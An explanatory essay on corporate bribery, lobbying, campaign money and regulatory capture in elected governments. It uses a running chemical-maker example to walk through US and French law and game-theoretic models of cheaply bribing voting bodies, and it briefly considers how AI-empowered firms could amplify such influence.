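# Corporate bribery and lobbying of elected governments, and how AI could strengthen them

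## What is the difference between bribery, lobbying and capture?

Corporate influence on government is the attempt by companies to shape the laws, contracts and enforcement decisions that affect them. Some of it is criminal, as when a company pays an official in return for a decision. Most of it is legal, such as hiring lobbyists, paying for election advertising and sending experts to testify before committees. Elected governments are open to both kinds because voters delegate decisions to a fairly small number of people, whom anyone with a stake in a decision can find and approach. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here partly because new laws could greatly affect the companies that build it, and partly because any company can use it to influence government.

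Suppose a chemical maker learns that a bill before the US Congress contains a clause requiring it to test the groundwater around its plants, at a cost of $40 million a year. If the company gets the clause removed, the $40 million it saves each year is what economists call a rent, a gain that a firm gets from a government decision rather than from producing more or better goods. The company can try to get the clause removed in several ways, and American law treats them very differently.

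### Bribes and gratuities

A bribe is something of value given to an official in exchange for an official act. Suppose the chemical maker offers a senator $100,000 to vote for an amendment deleting the clause. The U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, the federal statute that covers members of Congress, makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise "anything of value" to influence an official act. The company is therefore guilty even if the senator refuses. It would also be guilty if it offered to pay her brother instead. The bribe doesn't have to be cash. The Justice Department's *Particular Elements*, a guide for prosecutors, includes intangible things and measures a bribe by the value the defendant placed on it, not its market price. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

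A gratuity is a reward for an official act, given without a bargain. For example, the senator might vote against the clause for her own reasons, and the company might then send her a watch to thank her. Federal law forbids this too, but the maximum sentence is two years.

Federal law treats state and local officials differently. In 2013 the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer wrote the mayor, James Snyder, a cheque for $13,000, which Snyder called a consulting fee. A jury convicted him of taking an illegal gratuity under a separate federal statute that carries up to ten years in prison. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three and held that this statute covers only bribes, which excludes rewards first agreed after the official has acted. A payment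 agreed beforehand is still a bribe, even if it is made a year later.

The majority worried that 19 million state and local officials would have to guess which thank-you gifts could send them to prison. It also thought it odd that Congress would punish a local gratuity five times as severely as a federal one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the law covers officials who corruptly take payments "intending to be influenced or rewarded", and thought the word "rewarded" clearly included gratuities. Under the majority's reading, if the groundwater clause were in a state bill, the chemical maker could pay a legislator after the vote without breaking this federal law, as long as they had made no deal beforehand. State or local rules might still forbid the payment, but those rules vary widely, and Indiana has no general ban on gratuities to local officials.

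### What counts as an official act

A payment is a bribe only if it is meant to buy an "official act", a term that covers less than it seems to. While Robert McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, whose company sold a supplement made from a compound found in tobacco. Williams wanted the state's public universities to study it. Prosecutors charged that, in return, the governor had arranged meetings for Williams, hosted events and contacted other officials, and a jury convicted him.

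In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a former governor's corruption conviction because the trial judge had let the jury count almost anything a governor customarily does as an official act. The Court held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter, and that the matter must involve a formal exercise of government power comparable to a lawsuit or a hearing before a committee. Setting up a meeting, making a call or hosting an event does not qualify on its own.

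A senator who takes the chemical maker's money commits a crime if she agrees in return to vote against the clause or to press the committee's chair to drop it, even if the agreement is unspoken and she never means to keep it. If she agrees only to introduce the company to the chair, she has not sold an official act, though a jury may treat the introduction as evidence of a larger bargain. Selling access, by itself, now falls outside the federal bribery statute. The Supreme Court reasoned that representative government assumes officials will hear from their constituents, and that a broader rule would make them afraid to help a union worried about a plant closing if the union had once given to their campaign.

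### Campaign money

A campaign contribution is money given to a candidate or party to pay for an election campaign. It is a bribe only if prosecutors can prove that the donor gave it in exchange for an official act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, corporations may not contribute to federal candidates. But the chemical maker can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary gifts from its managers and shareholders and passes them on in limited amounts. Its executives can also give their own money.

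A company can spend its own funds more freely on independent expenditures, which pay for election messages that the spender does not coordinate with a candidate. Congress had banned corporations from paying for these out of their treasuries, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), five Supreme Court justices struck down the ban as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They reasoned that an advertisement not arranged with the candidate is worth less to the candidate and is less likely to be given in exchange for a promise. They kept the disclosure rules. The chemical maker may therefore spend $5 million on advertisements against the senator who wrote the clause. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a company might not even have to run the advertisements, since threatening to do so could be enough to change a politician's position.

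The decision and a later case, *SpeechNow*, led to the super PAC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. A super PAC is a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI companies and their investors now fund super PACs too. Corporations may give any amount, but federal contractors and foreign nationals may not contribute, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Super PACs are less separate from candidates than the definition suggests. Former campaign staff run many of them, and recent FEC rulings let them work with campaigns on canvassing, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*.

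Super PACs must name their donors. Dark money is political spending whose original donors are not disclosed. In the usual method, described in USAFacts' *Dark money definition*, the chemical maker gives to a nonprofit, such as a trade association, whose main purpose is not elections and which need not name its donors. The nonprofit buys advertisements or passes the money to a super PAC, which then reports only the nonprofit as the donor. Massoglia counted at least $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 federal elections, up from $1 billion in 2020, and $1.3 billion of the 2024 money went through super PACs. The true total for 2024 is probably higher, because some spending, such as payments to online influencers, leaves no public record. A bribe is still a bribe when it is paid through one of these legal vehicles, as when the Ohio utility FirstEnergy paid its bribes through this kind of nonprofit.

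### Lobbying

Lobbying is contacting officials, usually for pay, to influence their decisions. The chemical maker's lobbyist might bring the committee's staff a hydrologist's report, a list of jobs in the chair's district and a draft of the bill with the clause already removed. All of this is legal. Federal law mostly requires disclosure, because Congress reasoned in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* that the public will trust government more if it knows who is paying to influence it.

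Only some lobbying has to be disclosed. The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbying contact as almost any communication with a senior official or congressional employee, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules, contracts or nominations. But a person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one such contact for pay, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their work for that client over three months. A chief executive who phones two senators a month would not qualify as a lobbyist. Committee testimony, published articles and written answers to an official's request for specific information do not count as contacts.

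### Where other countries draw the lines

The main international agreement on corporate bribery is the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Governments signed it in 1997, and it requires them to punish anyone who bribes foreign officials, including legislators, to win business or some other improper advantage abroad. The United States had passed such a law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, in 1977. The Convention does not cover the officials who take bribes, and it leaves each country to set its own rules on lobbying and campaign finance.

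France sets its legal limits differently from the United States. Since 1995 it has barred companies from giving to candidates or parties, and it caps what candidates may spend. Its penal code punishes officials who take a reward for something they have already done, which the ruling in *Snyder* excluded from the American statute on state and local officials. France also has an offence of trading in influence, which covers an official who takes money to use real or supposed influence over somebody else's decision. A paid introduction like the one in *McDonnell* could well fall under it. French companies still lobby, and since 2017 they have had to do so on a public register.

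### Capture

Bribery and lobbying are actions, while capture is a state in which a public body regularly serves a private interest it is supposed to govern. Deleting one clause for the chemical industry does not mean a committee has been captured. But if the committee asks the industry's opinion before every draft, hires its staff from the industry and hardly ever opposes it, the committee has been captured, quite possibly without anyone breaking a law.

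The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies this idea to technology. It argues that agencies without their own expertise turn to industry experts, so the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and those rules then entrench their dominance. It concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the general law of fraud, injury and contract. That conclusion does not follow from capture alone, because the chemical maker profits when a rule disappears, and a legislature that keeps failing to write a rule may be as captured as one that writes a bad one.

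### Two ideas of corruption

Bribery law treats corruption as an exchange between individuals. In *Ethics in Congress* (1995), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "institutional corruption", in which an official gains something political, such as campaign funds, and serves the donor in a way that bypasses the normal process and tends to damage the institution. This can happen without anyone having a corrupt motive. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig developed the idea in *Republic, Lost* (2011). He argued that the framers of the Constitution meant Congress to depend on the people alone, but members who must constantly raise money also come to depend on their funders, who are not the same group as the people. In his view, this dependence is legal but diverts Congress from its purpose.

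Even if nobody offers the senator anything, she might leave the groundwater clause out of her draft because she knows that the chemical industry pays for much of her party's advertising, and that a super PAC helped to defeat the last member who crossed the industry. This is not corruption on the exchange view, but it is the central case of corruption on Lessig's view.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what the institution's purpose is and how much dependence is too much. The majority in *Citizens United* made roughly this objection, reasoning that elected officials naturally favour their supporters and that a theory of corruption based on influence is, in a phrase it quoted, "unbounded and susceptible to no limiting principle". The Court repeated the point in June 2026, when it struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to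 the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), only the exchange of contributions for official action, or the appearance of it, can now justify restrictions on campaign money, and "undue influence" cannot. The limits on what individuals and PACs may give to parties survived, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* notes. Under American law, Congress therefore cannot limit campaign money on the ground of institutional corruption, though people can still criticise Congress for it.

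Lobbying has a positive defence as well. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and companies hold that right too. Lobbyists also bring information. A senator who votes on hundreds of bills cannot know how water moves under a particular factory, but the company may. If the clause demands a test that no laboratory can perform, deleting it is the right decision and the lobbyist has done the public a service. This is a good argument for hearing the company, but a weaker one for a system in which only the company can afford to lobby. The Supreme Court conceded in *Citizens United* that smaller corporations may lack the resources to lobby, and the people who drink the groundwater are likely to have even less money for it.

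### AI-empowered firms, and the period before AGI

An AI-empowered firm is a company whose power to influence government grows through AI that it builds, sells or uses. The chemical maker only uses AI. It might buy a system that reads every draft of every bill, finds the groundwater clause on the day it appears and proposes new wording by that evening. Its rivals, environmental groups and the committee's own staff can buy the same system, so any advantage comes from having more money or acting sooner.

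Companies that build AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, or make chips for it, such as Nvidia, have advantages that others cannot simply buy. They understand the technology better than the legislators who want to regulate it, and they may have stronger systems than the ones they sell. Bills to regulate AI would also apply to their own products, so each of them is an interested party, whichever rules it favours. A company that asks for strict safety rules may sincerely believe in them and still profit if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

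Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Until it exists, a company that wants something from a government still has to persuade officials, rely on employees who may refuse an order or report a crime, and contend with voters who can remove its allies. What scholars and prosecutors have learned about bribery and lobbying therefore still applies, though AI changes how much these methods cost and how likely they are to work. A company that controlled AGI might need far fewer of those people, and a government might not be able to restrain it at all. There is no agreed test for when AI becomes AGI, and a company could gain much of its independence from officials, employees and voters before anyone announces that AGI has arrived.

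## Why can a voting body be cheaper to bribe than one person?

A company can bribe a committee for less than any one member would have charged to make the decision alone, even though it has more people to pay. Each member controls only one vote, and if her colleagues are going to pass the proposal anyway, she gives up nothing by selling hers. If the company convinces every member that the others will pass it, each will sell her vote for little.

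### A committee bought for three cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes the most extreme case. Suppose a three-member subcommittee must vote on the chemical maker's amendment deleting the groundwater clause, and two yes votes will pass it. All three members dislike the amendment. If it passed, each would need at least $100,000 to make up for the harm she sees in it. Call this amount θ (theta). If one member could decide alone, the company would have to pay her at least θ.

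The company instead makes the same promise to all three. It will pay each member a penny for voting yes, plus $100,000 if her vote turns out to be pivotal, meaning that it changes the result, given how the others vote. Each member then faces these payoffs:

| Her vote | Both others vote no | The others split | Both others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | −θ |
| Yes | 1¢ | −θ + θ + 1¢ = 1¢ | −θ + 1¢ |

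In every column, she does better by a penny if she votes yes. When both colleagues vote no, the amendment fails whatever she does, so voting yes simply gains her the penny. When both vote yes, it passes whatever she does, and she loses θ either way. Her yes vote causes that loss only when the others split, and then the company compensates her in full. Game theorists call voting yes her dominant strategy because it is her best choice whatever the others do.

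Her colleagues face the same table, so all three vote yes. The amendment passes three to none, and no single vote was pivotal, because a majority of two would have remained if any one member had voted no. The company therefore owes nobody the $100,000. It pays three cents in total, and the members are together $300,000 worse off.

Agreeing beforehand to vote no does not help the committee members, because each still gains a penny by breaking the agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The committee would also pass the amendment for a company that stood to make only a dollar from it, whereas a single official would turn away any company that stood to make less than $100,000.

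In an earlier draft, Dal Bó applied the same reasoning to a president who warns regulators that they will lose their jobs if a bad project goes through. A regulator who decides alone will then want a bribe worth at least as much as the job. The warning doesn't protect a committee whose members all lose their jobs together, because no member can save her own job by voting no.

The scheme works in a body of any size, under any voting rule except unanimity, as long as the company makes its promise to at least one more member than it needs to win the vote. If the company approached only two members of the subcommittee, both votes would be pivotal and it would owe $200,000.

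### What the scheme depends on

The company has to see how every member voted to tell whose vote was pivotal. The members must care only about whether the amendment passes, not about how they themselves vote. They must be unable to make binding deals with one another, and the company must have no rival bidder.

They must also believe that the company would pay. No court will enforce a bribe, so Dal Bó assumes that a company which deals with legislatures for decades will protect its reputation for keeping promises. The draft also considers what happens if members disbelieve any set of offers that adds up to more than the company stands to gain. If everyone can see all the offers, the company still gets its way for almost nothing, provided that its gain exceeds the losses of some pair of members, so that it could afford to pay a majority. The company therefore benefits from looking rich or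 desperate to win, which a buyer would normally try to hide.

The promise is also complicated because it depends on what other people do. Dal Bó found that a company that can only offer a flat price for a yes vote must pay two of the three members slightly more than θ each to be sure of winning. As common sense suggests, the subcommittee then costs more than one official, about $200,000 instead of $100,000.

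### Simple bribes and private losses

That result assumes that everyone knows how much each member would lose. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that flat bribes can be cheap too. In its main example, each of three members has a private loss that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The company knows this range but not the individual losses. It announces its bribes publicly and wants to be certain of winning, even if the members respond in the way that suits it least.

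Suppose the company bribes two members, and the third votes no. Each bribed member knows that if the other votes yes, her own vote will decide the outcome. Her loss might be close to 1, so the company has to offer each of them 1, or 2 in total.

Now suppose it offers all three the same bribe, b. A member will accept if b is greater than her loss multiplied by the chance that her vote is pivotal. Say that members vote yes when their losses are below some cutoff v. Each colleague then votes yes with probability v, and the chance that exactly one of two colleagues does so is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v is undecided when

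b = v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v).

The right-hand side starts at 0, rises to a maximum of 8/27 when v is 2/3, and falls back to 0 when v is 1. If the company offers slightly more than 8/27, no cutoff below 1 can hold, because the members just above it would rather take the money. So everyone votes yes, and the company pays three such bribes, which total just over 8/9, or about $89,000 if 1 stands for $100,000. Bribing two members would have cost $200,000, and being sure of a single official with the same range of possible losses would have cost $100,000.

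The result depends on members being uncertain about each other's losses. Suppose everyone knows that each of the three members would lose 1/2 if the amendment passed, and the company offers each of them 1/4 to vote for it. One member might accept while the other two refuse. Each of those two knows that her vote would be decisive, and 1/4 does not make up for a loss of 1/2, so the amendment fails. When losses are private and vary enough, members cannot rely on this arrangement, because a colleague who was supposed to refuse may lose little from the amendment and accept the bribe.

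### Why the company pays more people than it needs

Each extra bribe costs money, but it also makes every other member less likely to cast the deciding vote, so the company can pay them all less. Louis-Sidois and Musolff proved that, when bribes are equal and the bribed members all follow the same rule, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about one and a half times as many members as the votes needed. If the body is too small for that, the company bribes everyone. In a chamber of 100 that passes bills with 51 votes, it would bribe at least 76 members. The company bribes more members when the losses vary more, and it bribes all of them when the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

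In this evenly spread case, the total cost is the number of votes needed, m, multiplied by the chance of getting exactly m yes votes if each of the n members voted yes with probability m/n. The table shows this cost for several bodies, with the largest possible individual loss again set to 1.

| Members | Votes needed | Total cost of the cheapest bribes | Cost of paying only the votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
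| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 100 | 51 | 4.1 | 51 |
| 435 | 218 | 8.3 | 218 |
| 100 | 67 | 5.7 | 67 |
| 100 | 90 | 11.9 | 90 |
| 100 | 99 | 36.6 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Larger bodies cost more to bribe, but not in proportion to their size. A chamber of 435 costs only about twice as much as a chamber of 100, because each member is less likely to cast the deciding vote and so accepts a smaller bribe. If the largest possible loss is $100,000, the company pays each member of the smaller chamber about $4,100 and each member of the larger one about $1,900. Raising the threshold in the smaller chamber from 51 votes to 67 increases the cost by less than half. The cost rises steeply only near unanimity, because every member then knows they can stop the proposal.

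These figures assume that everyone votes at once. When members vote in turn, as US senators do in a roll call, early voters can take the money and rely on later ones to reject the proposal. Louis-Sidois and Musolff calculated that this makes a large body even cheaper to bribe. A chamber of 100 that needs 51 votes would cost 2 instead of 4.1. With three members, however, voting in turn raises the cost from 0.89 to 1.5.

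### Cheap bribes as a failure to coordinate

*Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994), published thirteen years before Dal Bó's article, argued that legislators may sell their votes cheaply simply because each expects the others to. It compared an autocrat with a legislature of five. A law is worth 14 to a lobbyist, but the autocrat would lose 50 if it passed because it would make a revolution more likely, so he refuses to sell it. In the legislature, each member loses 10 if the law passes, however she votes, because voters blame the whole body. She loses 5 if she votes yes and it fails. If the law passes, the five members together lose 50, the same as the autocrat.

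If the legislators expect one another to vote no, the lobbyist would have to pay three of them 5 each. The total of 15 is more than the law is worth to him, so the law fails. But if they expect one another to vote yes, each will lose 10 however they vote, so each will accept a tiny bribe. Both outcomes are stable. Rasmusen and Ramseyer concluded that such a lobbyist should spend his money on convincing legislators that he will win. If the law is worth 80 to him, he could afford the 15, so no legislator can rely on the others to refuse. The law then passes for almost nothing, although an autocrat would have charged at least 50 for it.

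In this model, unlike Dal Bó's, legislators can benefit from talking to each other. If they convince each other that they will all vote no on the law worth 14, none of them has a reason to back out. The model may also explain why legislatures ban bribery and pay for enforcement, since members give up little by outlawing bribes that would have earned them very little.

### Rival buyers

A second buyer usually raises the price, and it gives the first buyer a different reason to buy more than a bare majority. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who move in turn, where the losing side always gets a last chance to win votes back. Suppose three members have no view of their own, and an environmental group would spend up to $120,000 to defeat the chemical maker's amendment. If the company buys two votes, the group needs to win back only one, so the company must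 pay each of the two members $120,000, or $240,000 in total. If the company buys all three, the group must win back two, so paying each member $60,000 is enough to deter the group, and the total falls to $180,000.

The extra vote saves money here by making a counterattack more expensive, whether or not any member thinks she is pivotal. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged the mistake in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and corrected the condition by adding an assumption. The example above does not depend on that condition.

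Competition offers less protection than these figures suggest. Dal Bó notes that free capture disappears once a second buyer is present, but can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little. The people who drink the groundwater would have to organise before they could bid. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, modelled two parties competing for voters and found that total payments tend to be much smaller when the parties buy votes up front than when they can only promise benefits that depend on winning. They point to historical claims that the sums paid for votes in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot were small.

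### Accountability, parties and voting rules

A member's own yes vote may also hurt her, whether or not the amendment passes, because her constituents see it and hold it against her. Suppose it would take a payment of c to make up for this. The company can pay c to all three members and also make the pivotal promise, which costs 3c in total, or it can buy two members outright for θ + c each. With θ still at $100,000 and c at $20,000, the first method is cheaper, and the price of the subcommittee rises from three cents to $60,000. If c is $300,000, buying two members outright is cheaper, at $800,000 instead of $900,000.

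Rasmusen and Ramseyer likewise predict larger bribes where voters are better informed, because those voters punish individual members rather than the legislature as a whole. Party leaders can weaken this effect. Judy Topinka, an Illinois state senator, described how the two sides would each agree to supply a certain number of votes for an unpopular measure so that members from swing districts did not have to vote for it. A voter who checks only her own representative's record would learn little from such a vote.

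Parties can also protect a legislature by enforcing deals between its members. If the three members could bind themselves in advance, so that anyone who voted yes had to pay those who voted no, they could raise the price to the full amount the company stood to gain. Legislators rarely pay each other, but a disciplined party can punish a member who breaks ranks. A party can also sell laws itself. Rasmusen and Ramseyer compare its leader to the head of a cartel, who decides which laws to sell and refuses to sell them for too little. A strong party can therefore make bribery more expensive without making it rarer. They cite one estimate that members of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party received $2.5 billion in assorted payoffs between 1966 and 1975.

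Under a unanimity rule the pivotal trick fails, because every yes vote is pivotal and the company must compensate everyone. Dal Bó also considered letting members switch to unanimity after hearing the company's offers. The company can then no longer capture the vote for free, but the price depends on how many members it takes to switch. If all three must agree, the company can pay one of them $100,000 to block the change. If any one of them can demand it, the company has to pay all three, or $300,000. Dal Bó sees something similar in Congress, where leaders can give more people the power to stop a bill by sending it through additional committees.

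All this protects a body only against a company that wants something passed. Many companies want to stop a bill, and a high threshold makes this easier. If a chamber of 100 needs 67 votes to pass the groundwater rules, 34 members can defeat them. By Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula, a company could secure those 34 votes for about 2.9, half the cost of securing 67. If passing the rules requires a unanimous vote, the company needs only one no vote and can be sure of getting it for less than 0.4.

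### When should votes be secret?

If the subcommittee votes in secret, the company cannot tell who was pivotal, so it can only offer to pay when the amendment passes. The constituents cannot tell who voted yes either, and Dal Bó assumes that they throw out all the members when a bad proposal passes. Each member then loses θ + c, and the company must compensate two of them in full, paying 2(θ + c).

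When votes are public, the company pays either 3c or 2(θ + c), whichever is less. When votes are secret, it pays 2(θ + c), so secrecy raises the price only if c is less than 2θ. If θ is $100,000 and c is $20,000, the company pays $60,000 when the vote is public and $240,000 when it is secret. With the same θ, once c passes $200,000, it pays the same either way.

This explains why countries keep ballots secret in general elections but usually not in legislatures. An ordinary voter represents nobody else, so c is zero, and publishing her vote would only help someone who wanted to buy it. Even with a secret ballot, a buyer could tie payments to the share of the vote. In theory, some complicated schemes of this kind could work in large groups, but the buyer would have to announce them to everyone, perhaps by advertising the bribes in the mass media.

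Legislators answer to voters, and if voters punish bad votes severely, publishing how each legislator voted doesn't weaken the protection against bribery. Publication also lets voters remove the members who sold their votes and keep the rest, which should make the legislature more honest over time.

The argument for public votes fails if constituents are badly informed. They may not recognise a bad vote, or may even reward their representative for it, in which case publicity makes the legislature cheaper to buy. The argument also fails if the buyer can compensate the constituents themselves. A company would find that difficult, but a government can promise a road or a hospital to each district whose representative votes as it wants.

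### How well the models fit real legislatures

Nobody has documented a company buying a legislature very cheaply with pivotal bribes, and there are good reasons to doubt that one could. Each additional member who hears the offer might report it, and these models mostly leave out the risk of prosecution. Promising $100,000 is a crime even if the company never pays it. But real members disagree about most bills, which makes the company's job easier because it can start with those who already support its position.

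Many valuable favours never come to a vote. A committee chair can drop a clause from a draft, and any member can telephone an agency on a company's behalf. The company is then bribing one person, so the reasoning about pivotal votes does not apply. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that the price may still be low, because a company that can get the same favour from any of several hundred legislators can make them compete for the bribe.

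The historical evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the 1790s, Georgia's legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value, in return for bribes of about $1,000 each. All but two of the legislators involved lost their seats at the next election. The legislature appears to have sold the decision for less than its members lost by it, but the case is weak evidence because people remember such cases for how small the bribes were. Lopsided votes are also weak evidence, because Dal Bó's model allows any result from one vote more than a majority up to unanimity, and political scientists have several explanations for large majorities that don't involve bribery. Dal Bó offers free capture as one solution to the Tullock paradox, the puzzle that firms spend far less on influence than the policies they seek are worth, but the models alone can't show how much of the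 puzzle it explains.

In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, the savings from simple offers disappear if each member sees only her own offer. She has no reason to think the company has paid more members than it needs, so she assumes that her vote is pivotal and asks for her full price. A criminal bribe usually has to stay hidden, and although campaign spending is visible to everyone, a company cannot legally promise it in return for a vote.

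A threat may get around this. Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out that their results also hold if the buyer punishes members who vote no instead of paying those who vote yes. The company would need a fund as large as the bribes, but would spend none of it if every member gave in. Independent election spending gives companies a legal way to make a similar threat, as Justice Stevens warned in *Citizens United*.

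## Why do voters often fail to stop it?

A legislator who expects her constituents to punish a bad vote will charge more for it or refuse to sell it. But legislators usually have little to fear, because few voters will hear about the decision, and those who hear about it have little reason to act on it.

### A dollar each

Suppose the chemical maker wants the government to ban a cheaper foreign solvent. The ban would let the company raise its prices and earn an extra $100 million. Since the solvent goes into paint and cleaning products, the ban would cost each of 100 million people one dollar.

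The company would spend up to $100 million to get the ban, which would cost each customer about a dollar. A customer who spent ten minutes writing to her senator would probably lose more than she gained, even if her letter were certain to kill the ban, because ten minutes of her time is worth more than a dollar. A campaign on everyone's behalf might cost only $5 million, or five cents a person, but she would save her dollar if it succeeded whether or not she contributed, and her five cents would not change the outcome.

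The economist Mancur Olson set out this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The problem is milder in a small industry. If a $5 million lobbying campaign would bring in $20 million for each of five companies that make solvents, any one of them could pay for it alone and still come out $15 million ahead.

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) applied this reasoning to regulation, treating it as a product that industries buy from politicians. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* (Carrigan and Coglianese) lists the four things Stigler thought industries wanted: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules about substitute or complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are usually not an industry's first choice, because new competitors can claim a share of them.

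Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states set stricter limits on truck weights where railway hauls were shorter, which meant trucks competed more closely with trains. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have had looser limits because they had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. The theory also fitted the following years badly, when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry had opposed. These changes show that a concentrated interest can lose despite its advantage over a scattered one.

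### What a voter has reason to know

Voters wouldn't need to organise if each of them noticed the solvent ban and held it against the people responsible. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that most voters have little reason to find out about such things, an idea now called rational ignorance. Suppose a voter would need an hour to learn who supported the ban, has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, and would gain a dollar from repeal. Even if the right candidate would certainly repeal the ban once elected, that hour gains her, on average, a ten-millionth of a dollar.

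Someone who calculated like this would probably not vote at all. A voter who cares about the other 100 million people as much as herself would value the repeal at $100 million, which makes her hour of reading worth about $10. That might be enough for her to read about one rule. But legislators and agencies make thousands of decisions between elections, and she cannot spend an hour on each.

A voter also has only one vote to judge all of her senator's decisions. If she agrees with the senator about taxes, abortion and foreign policy, she is unlikely to elect the opponent over a decision about a solvent. A senator who takes the popular side on the few issues that decide elections can therefore grant many small favours.

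Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, model two parties that each have some fixed positions and some flexible ones. In the model, the party whose fixed positions are more popular is more likely to cater to special interests on its flexible ones. Both parties give more weight to public welfare when more voters are informed, and more weight to contributions when advertising works better on uninformed voters.

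### Legislators who need help

A senator who wants to do the right thing still has to find out what it is and get it through Congress. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mainly help with these tasks. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds.

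One explanation is that legislators have more causes than staff time. Suppose a senator already dislikes a groundwater clause that a chemical maker opposes. Her staff has 100 hours a week and spends ten of them on the clause. The company's lobbyist offers to add an hour of analysis, drafting and vote counting for every hour her staff puts in. Each staff hour spent on groundwater now gets twice as much done, so she might raise her staff's time to 20 hours. The company's side would then get 40 hours of work instead of ten, and some other cause, such as veterans' housing, would lose ten.

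Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, which requires the recipient to contribute her own resources. If the lobbyist had instead handed over a finished speech that the senator already planned to give, her staff could have spent most of the time saved on other things.

The lobbyist has changed how hard the senator works on each of the things she believes in, but not her mind. She still votes as she always said she would, so a voter who checked her record would find nothing wrong with it. Hall and Miler (2021) extend the idea to the oversight of agencies, where lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge an agency's decisions.

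This theory presents lobbying more favorably than the vote-buying models do. It explains why legislators also welcome public interest groups that do good research but have no money for campaigns. But even if a senator agrees with the people who drink the groundwater, they may have no one to draft her amendment.

### Agencies with too much to read

Congress leaves much of the detail of laws to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff are not elected. Outsiders can influence these agencies for years after the public has lost interest in the original law. An agency that proposes a rule must normally invite comments and consider all of them. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that this openness can backfire, because the law does almost nothing to make people keep their comments short or useful.

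A company with enough lawyers and scientists can send letters, studies, follow-up memos and petitions throughout the life of a rule, and the agency's staff has to deal with all of it. Smaller groups can't afford to keep up, so they drop out, and the staff hears mostly from the company. Wagner calls the result "information capture". It can happen even when officials are determined to resist the industry, and even when nobody is trying to overwhelm them.

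Recent evidence on AI policy gives this theory only limited support. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture through public comments alone.

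A count of citations in public comments would miss much of what Wagner's theory covers, including meetings, phone calls and arguments after a rule is published. For example, E&E News' *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback* reports that the head of a trade group asked an EPA employee to go over a draft rule. The employee said he could not share it before publication, but he welcomed suggestions and offered another call. The final version gave coke plants until mid-2027 to start monitoring for benzene, which causes cancer. Because the EPA had used an emergency procedure, it did not have to give the public advance notice or a chance to comment.

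Walters (2019) found agencies harder to influence. The study traced every petition for a new or changed rule that three agencies received from 2000 to 2016. Businesses may have petitioned more often than other groups, but the agencies were mostly even-handed and granted little. When they acted, they tended to revise or soften existing rules in small steps. A company facing a costly rule may want exactly that, though a small revision can also fix a real mistake.

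### The next job

Officials may later work for the companies they oversee, a pattern known as the revolving door. Suppose an EPA official earns $150,000 a year and knows that a chemical maker she regulates pays former regulators $400,000. Even if the company never bribes her with the promise of a job, she may decide not to antagonize it.

The prospect of a company job could also make a regulator stricter. Companies hire former regulators partly because they understand the rules, and an official who has enforced a demanding rule has more expertise to offer. So the revolving door may sometimes produce rules that are too complicated rather than too weak.

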